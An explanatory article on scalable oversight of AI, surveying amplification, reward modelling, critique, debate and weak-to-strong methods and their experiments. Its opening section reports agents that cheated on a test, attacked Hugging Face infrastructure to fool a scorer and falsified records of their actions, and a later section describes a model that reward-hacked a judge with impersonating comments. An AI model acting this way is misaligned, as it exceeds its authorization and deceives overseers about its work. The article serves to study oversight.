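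The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed a scorer would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

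OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. Such attempts to get round the rules became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and OpenAI thinks the rewards may have encouraged them. This is the problem of missed errors in a frontier model, with an automated grader in place of a human reviewer. Evaluation awareness also played a part. The agents' guesses about how the test would be scored led them to break more rules, rather than to feign good behaviour.

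The incident is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's public safeguards work, because the company had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. Its reasoning monitors were not running either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Instead, the company detected the activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. An internal team had seen an agent using such a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

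Both figures come from OpenAI, and the independent investigation did not cover how well its safeguards work. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the estimate may be too optimistic. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough. As a rough calculation, it would leave seven of 700 attackers, and the July attack grew from discoveries that single agents made and shared.

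The agents' reasoning gave a monitor plenty to find. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined in, although a few refused. Agents falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small experiments that were easy to spot. They showed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in a summary published under the report's title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, their notes were hard to follow without a lot of context, and a model that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might write something different.

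The investigators observed a large group of agents chasing a test score, with no sign of a hidden long-term aim. The incident showed that capable agents can defeat a barrier that the developer had tested and trusted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could seize control of computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This scenario assumes that capability grows while misalignment and safeguards stay much as they were. OpenAI has since tightened its training and monitoring, so misalignment and safeguards may not stay the same. But Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

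### Where greater capability helps

Some mitigations have improved as models became more capable. Anthropic's classifiers came to need far less compute, and biological safeguards that an expert could once beat in minutes later took hours to beat. Zhou's formula also gives a reason for optimism about feedback training, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors that reviewers could mistake for correct answers. The re-run of Wen and colleagues' experiment fits this, because the newer model had the full passages and could earn approval by being right. But people give better models harder tasks, where accuracy may be low again and reviewers less able to notice errors.

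Better instruction-following should reduce the need for outside controls, but there is little evidence that models follow instructions better as they become more capable. OpenAI's hundredfold figure compares two set-ups, so it shows only that instructions and controls can restrain a capable model. In July, the agents spent days trying to get round clear instructions about which methods counted. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

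AI can also help with review. Wang's larger judges let fewer errors through than smaller ones from the same family, and OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. The outside investigators could not have done their work without AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to search and summarise about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long.

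Those agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and they made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators wrote that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had enough time. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

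## How is scalable oversight supposed to work?

The outsiders who investigated the July incident needed AI agents to read the transcripts, but they could not be sure that those agents were honest. Scalable oversight aims to give people AI help they can trust when training a model or checking finished work. Each method depends on an assumption about what people or weaker models can contribute. As of October 2026, no leading AI company had documented using such methods in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

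### From scarce judgements to impossible ones

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. For example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot could judge its work properly by inspecting a room for a few hours, but not after every training attempt. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that signal may learn to push the dirt under the rug.

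*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem more ambitiously, as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The robot's owner can reach a correct judgement by spending more time, but the supervisor of such a system may not be able to, however much time or effort they spend.

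Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their examples include setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. A developer could wait to see how the model's decisions turn out, but this is very slow. If the task is to choose between two designs for a public transit system, each result takes about ten years to arrive.

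To compare the methods, suppose a model writes a banking program made of 1,000 functions, which are self-contained pieces of code. The login function relies on a library, a collection of ready-made code. According to its documentation, the library rejects empty passwords, but the version installed on the bank's computers accepts them. A reviewer who has time to read 100 randomly chosen functions has a 10% chance of reading the login function. Even then, the reviewer would probably trust the documentation.

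### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answers alone. Christiano and colleagues describe a cycle:

1. The person splits a question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
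4. The model trains on the original question and the final answer, without the steps in between.
5. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer without its help. It can then help with slightly harder questions, learn from those, and so on. If the person splits every question into five subquestions, then after ten further rounds the model is imitating the combined result of nearly ten million small judgements (5^10). Nobody has to make that many, because a second model learns how the person splits questions and combines answers, and does most of this work.

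In the banking example, the reviewer might ask whether the login function rejects everyone without the right password. The model learned to answer such questions in an earlier round, from cases where a person had asked what the library does with an empty password and which version was installed. The reviewer can look up small parts of the program when necessary but never has to read all of it.

The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. Even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and they expect copies of a model to be easier to manage because they have no office politics or conflicting interests. But the copies would be easier to manage only if each one is really trying to answer the question it receives, which is part of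 what oversight is supposed to ensure.

Some tasks may also be hard to split. One copy could correctly report what the library's documentation says and another could correctly list the installed versions, but the flaw would go unnoticed if nobody asked whether the documentation matched the installed version. Christiano and colleagues' experiments do not show how often this would happen, because a hand-written algorithm split the tasks instead of a person.

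Errors can also build up. Suppose an answer depends on five subanswers, each of which depends on five more. If each of those 25 is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right only 78% of the time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that adds a check on the model itself. Whenever the model changes, the person inspects it with the help of copies of the model.

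### Recursive reward modelling

Reward models work only where people can rate the output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed training models to help the raters. The first helper models learn tasks that people can rate alone. They then help people rate the output of a more capable model, which can then help rate the next one.

For example, a person training a model to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every novel in full. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether a helper had done it well. For the banking program, helpers could write tests, explain what each function does and search for known security flaws.

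In Christiano and colleagues' version of amplification, the model copies the answer that the person and the helpers produced. In recursive reward modelling, the model finds its own solution, and the person and the helpers only rate it. The model can therefore find solutions that they could not have found, but it can also exploit anything they overlook when rating.

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They would also ask the model for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. However, the experiments on feedback training showed that models can learn to give convincing but wrong explanations.

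The rating also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks which library versions are installed, training does not reward the model for getting them right. Leike and colleagues suggest that one helper could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions.

In one approach to scalable oversight, each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. It is an open question whether small mistakes by one model lead to larger mistakes in the next. If they don't, trust in the first model could extend to all its successors, as in a proof by induction. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models such a chain. If each step has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that five steps in a row all work is only 59%. Smaller jumps in ability make each step safer but require more steps, so the best number of steps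 depends on how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap between the overseer and the stronger model widens.

### Critique by models

A simpler form of help is a critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's work and reports them to a person. For the banking program, the critic might tell the reviewer to try logging in with an empty password. The critic may have to search all 1,000 functions to find this flaw, but the reviewer can confirm it in seconds with one test, without reading any code. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

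Critique works if the critic can find the important flaws and reports them, and if the person can tell real flaws from invented ones. A confirmed flaw is strong evidence against the program. If the critic reports no flaws, that is much weaker evidence that the program is sound, because the critic may have missed a flaw or found one and not reported it.

The human reviewer can make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues analyse a review in which the reviewer rejects a claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. More checks catch more false claims, but each check also adds a chance of rejecting a true one. If a reviewer wrongly fails 1% of correct functions, a perfect program has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks. A good critic helps by directing the reviewer to the few checks most likely to reveal a flaw.

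### Debate

A critique may be too hard for the person to judge, or may itself contain a flaw that another model has to point out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, follow this idea to its conclusion and let two models argue until a person can decide between them:

1. Both models, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements.
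3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

The debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In an example from Irving and colleagues about choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge does not hear every consideration about beaches and weather. Each debater attacks the point that seems weakest, so if a case survives the attack, the rest of it is probably sound. For the same reason, a debater who abandons an answer halfway through loses.

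In a debate about the banking program, Bob might claim that the login function accepts an empty password. Alice goes through the function line by line and argues that the library would reject one. Bob disputes this, and Alice cites the documentation. Bob replies that the installed version behaves differently. The judge can now settle the argument by checking that version, without understanding the rest of the program. This example is adapted from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

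Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments and give several reasons it might be false. Judges may cling to a false belief whatever the honest debater argues. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. Training could also cycle, because once both debaters become honest, they may lose the skill of exposing lies, and lying would become a winning strategy again.

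### What the complexity result proves

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The steps a polynomial-time method takes grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. At length 100, a method that takes the square of the length in steps takes 10,000, while one whose steps double with each added unit of length takes about 10^30.

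P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of P and NP, along with tasks such as perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Irving and colleagues compare these classes with ways of supervising a model. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P alone, and can answer questions in NP by checking a solution that one model proposes. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. In symbols, Alice can win with the answer "yes" if

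$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the debaters' statements in order, and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. Alice can open with a statement that leaves her a good answer to any reply from Bob, and so on until the judge agrees with her. If the correct answer is no, Bob has a winning strategy instead.

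Counting the prime numbers below a billion shows how this works. Alice gives a total for the whole range and for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until, after 30 rounds, a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. The same procedure can check a program that ran for a billion steps. Alice describes the computer's memory at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and the judge eventually checks one step.

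Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a computation of *s* operations, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits, or binary digits, of the debate. For about a million operations that is 23 bits. Twenty tell the judge which operation Bob means, and the other three give its two inputs and the result Alice claimed for it.

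These theorems assume a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy. The halving procedure also fails if the computation involves chance. Alice could describe a run in which every step is plausible but the whole run is extremely improbable, and Bob would have no single error to point to.

### Obfuscated arguments

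The assumption of unlimited computing power hides a serious problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into very hard ones. Both debaters may then know that one of the subclaims is false without being able to tell which.

Prime numbers again provide an example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds the factors of such numbers efficiently. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, Alice is defending a true statement and wins. If she splits the range he chooses into ten again each time, he has a one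 in a thousand chance of guessing right three times in a row.

The same can happen with software. Bank records might show that strangers have been getting into customers' accounts, so everyone knows the program has a flaw. Alice can still claim that each of its 1,000 functions is correct, and Bob may be unable to show which one is not. The judge sees Bob fail to refute any particular claim and sides with Alice. In cases like this, lying is easier than refuting a lie, the opposite of what debate assumes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that arguments of this kind arose naturally in earlier experiments.

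### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires her to break it into steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob can check every step by predicting what a person would say about it. He names one as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater can always win this way with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

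People often disagree, so one version of the method uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves one out because its method is flawed. She predicts that 75% of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of votes is fixed but large. Even if a small shift in the raters' opinions never changes the probability of the final answer by more than the same amount, the formula in the proof gives millions of votes on the disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the required resources grow, but not for estimating how much a real debate would need.

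The method also loses much of what made debate attractive. Alice has to explain every piece of the banking program in advance, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism, whereas in the original version she only has to explain the parts that Bob challenges. A very capable model might know that the program works without having an argument that a person could follow in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle such cases. They also assume that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

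### Prover–estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, the debaters can again focus on one part of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses in the same proportion if she did not.

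A simplified one-round example shows why obfuscation stops paying. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He also rates her overall claim as false, because it requires all ten. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

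$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is, so she can't profit from his uncertainty. If she is honest and knows the answers to her subclaims, she can still beat a dishonest Bob. The rewards grow each round, so her gain when his false estimates are finally checked against the truth outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. But the bound on his work grows more than eightfold with every extra subclaim per round, so Alice can't offer many at once. The protection against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a false answer to a particular question. This matters if a single flawed program could do great damage.

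An honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in its parts. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of changing. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong for them to lose their majority, so ρ = 4. A claim that all 1,000 functions of a program are correct is far less stable, with ρ = 1,000. In the worst case, a 0.1% chance of error in each function makes it certain that one of them is wrong.

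So the search for one hidden flaw is a hard case for this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply many overlapping tests, which together can show that the program probably works even if no single test is conclusive. If she can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but it makes the method less useful. The main theorem in an earlier version of the proof also contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

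### Can debaters learn the right answers?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that this line of theory has concentrated on the wrong question. Most of the proofs show that an honest debater has a winning strategy when the judge's way of deciding is known, but not that training will find it. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that advanced AI will outdo people mainly by solving the hardest problems in NP or PSPACE, since every computer faces much the same limits. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It probably succeeds because it has learned regularities in natural proteins, not because it can solve every conceivable case.

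Lechner and colleagues build their theory around learning. In their model, the debaters receive a series of questions. For each one, they propose an answer, argue about it and hear the verdict. They don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn at all, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

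Wrong verdicts can also cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues found cases in which debaters make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. If *d* is 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 mistakes. In standard online learning, where a system sees the label after each prediction, the number of extra mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels.

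These are constructed cases, so they don't show that language models would fail in the same way. Cooperation is also risky because two models rewarded for appearing honest could agree on consistent lies, which is why Irving and colleagues made the debaters compete. Cooperation is safe only if both models are already truth-seeking, which training has yet to ensure. But Lechner and colleagues are right that a winning strategy is of little use if training never finds it. The 2025 theorem on prover–estimator debate partly addresses this problem. It shows that Alice nearly always answers correctly once training has reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, but it doesn't show that training will reach one.

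### Weak-to-strong generalization

All the methods so far try to improve the supervisor's judgement. Weak-to-strong generalization accepts a weak supervisor and relies on the stronger model to do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. A weak model labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. Researchers then compare the student with a ceiling, the score that the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

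$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the result is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

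Researchers hope that the strong model already has the necessary ability from pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform. This is plausible if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, because they then contain no pattern for the strong model to learn. If the mistakes are systematic, the strong model may learn them too. A supervisor who approves every program that agrees with its documentation would teach the strong model to approve the banking program as well. *EnsemW2S* (2024) tries to produce better labels by combining several weak supervisors, which should help most when they make different mistakes.

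The formula can hide large differences in safety. With a ceiling of 80%, the gap recovered is 0.5 if the supervisor scores 78% and the student 79%. It is also 0.5 if the supervisor scores 20% and the student 50%, but this student gets half its answers wrong. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement. Researchers have to measure the effect on tasks with known answers and assume that it carries over.

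### What a sound method leaves open

Even if one of these methods made every judgement during training correct, the model could still behave badly in situations that training never covered. For example, a model that learned to review banking software honestly might act differently when it had control of the bank's computers. The plan by Shah and colleagues therefore also has developers work out where oversight is needed.

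Irving and colleagues do not expect debate to solve this problem, and they warn that a model could be dangerous during training even if it would have ended up honest. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose wishes a model should follow when people disagree. Automated AI research would also produce a huge volume of code and experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no research on how people could oversee it.

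Most of the methods judge a single answer, whereas an agent takes many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method for agents. Several weak overseers score each action the agent is considering, and also score a safe default such as doing nothing. The more their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default, the larger the penalty on that action. A number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the action's usefulness, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

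$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\text{harm} - \alpha)$$

Here α is the share of harmful outcomes the developer will tolerate, η sets the size of the adjustment, and harm is 1 if the action did damage and 0 if it did not. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In the long run, this keeps the share of harmful actions at or below about 5%, even if the agent's situations are chosen to cause trouble. But the system has to detect each harm to adjust for it, and it becomes more cautious only afterwards. The method therefore suits frequent, small mistakes, but not harms so severe that they must never happen.

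## What have experiments on scalable oversight found?

Researchers cannot test scalable oversight directly on work that people cannot check, because nobody has the correct answers needed to tell whether the supervisor judged the work well.

Researchers test scalable oversight on tasks with known answers and put the supervisor at a disadvantage to the model. The supervisor may be a person with no expertise in the subject, a judge who cannot see part of the evidence, or a less capable model. Debate and critique often help in these tests, but the gains are usually modest, and some disappear after a small change to the set-up. The supervisor's disadvantage is also almost always far smaller than the one people would face with a superhuman system.

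### People supervising a model that knows more

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment that researchers now call sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less knowledgeable group supervises the model, and the experts check how well the supervision worked. Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. People who talked with a language model before answering difficult questions did better than either the model or people working alone.

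Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and doubt that it shows much skill at supervision. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more about the questions they found hard. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted what the model said.

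If a person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest, the pair can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the model gets 70% of questions right, and the person knows 30% of the answers, spread evenly over the model's successes and failures. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, although the person never judges the model's arguments and so isn't really supervising it. The advantage shrinks as models learn the facts that people used to contribute.

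Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on ways to help people judge GPT-4's answers, and neither way gave an overall advantage. In the first, 192 people discussed questions outside their expertise with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

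Research on people working with AI supports the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. The newest experiments, from 2022 and 2023, did not show the overall loss.

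### Debate when the judge cannot see the evidence

In many early debate experiments, the debaters could read a long story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after longer debates than after consultancy, at least when skilled humans debated. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not improve accuracy over consultancy. Zhang and colleagues attributed many of the errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

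Khan and colleagues got better results from language models in 2024. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became stronger. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out a weakness in comparing debate with consultancy. One AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If it accepted answers from honest and dishonest consultants equally often, it would score only 50%, so almost any method would look good compared with consultancy.

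In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate against copies of itself and used a judge trained to give realistic probabilities. Debate was the only method they tested in which a stronger model led to significantly more accurate judgements.

Hiding the story from the judge tests whether debaters will bring out the evidence more than whether the judge can follow a difficult argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the story too. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others gave weak AI judges tasks in areas such as math, coding and logic without hiding any information from them. Debate still beat consultancy, but by smaller margins, and it did not consistently beat having the judge answer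 alone.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

Experiments show that debate can help even when no evidence is hidden from the judge, depending on who the judge is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

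The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because people finished less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group had begun well below it. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant. The best result came from combining several people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

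Results varied more with AI judges than with human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop may be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly without debate, so it could not help them as much as it helped people.

Elasky and colleagues identified a condition that may explain when debate works. In their experiments, one model solved a coding problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the first model defended its own solution without a critic present. This is a fairer comparison than forcing a consultant to argue for a wrong answer.

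Elasky and colleagues scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of critic and judge models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's view without checking it. For example, in the transcripts reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checks in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one.

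The experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed together, so it can't show which condition matters more. It does suggest that fewer rounds of argument could work nearly as well, since almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and further rounds rarely changed the verdict.

A judge who cannot follow an argument may do better with a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

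### Training models on the outcome of debates

Better verdicts do not guarantee a better model, and Elasky and colleagues did not use their verdicts to train one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and argue that the solution is wrong.

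The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress and to train a comparison model.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

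Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The usual measure of weak-to-strong generalization instead starts from the supervisor's own score, which was 66.7% here. By that measure, the model recovered about 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one.

The results from later in training matter more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

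But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words, and they think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step, the critic made up quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

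Wells and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, also found that critics learned to fool a weak judge with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy still improved. This can happen when the judge rejects too many solutions but rejects correct ones less often than incorrect ones, so correct solutions still earn more reward on average.

Another experiment raises doubt about the claim that the truth has an advantage in debate. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned only slowly, but the same model classified solutions accurately when they trained it to do just that. The model could therefore learn the right verdict more easily than it could learn to persuade the judge of it.

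Because such training is expensive, the research group Arcadia Alignment instead generated 50 solutions to each question and measured what would happen if a developer repeatedly picked the solution the judge rated highest. On coding questions, picking from larger samples lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. A round of replies helped further on code and visual puzzles but hurt on formal math proofs.

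Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from also selecting the most effective critiques, though its main experiment covered only 28 questions. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, by contrast, an untrained critic worked no better than no critic. The results may differ because of how strongly each experiment optimized the solver. Picking the best of a few dozen solutions can't teach the solver new strategies, whereas a long training run can, and a fixed critic may not be able to counter them.

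### Labels and critiques from weaker models

Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a strong model can outperform the weaker model whose labels it learned from. The size gap between the supervisor and the student affects how much the student gains. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a supervisor with 7 billion weights improved a student of the same size much more than a supervisor with 1.5 billion did. However, larger students tended to learn more from a given supervisor, so a wider gap is not always worse.

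Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that strong models can behave as intended on subjects the supervisor knows but remain misaligned on those it does not. A good average result can hide this dangerous pattern. People would have trouble spotting it in a superhuman model, because they could test the model's behaviour only where they knew what to look for.

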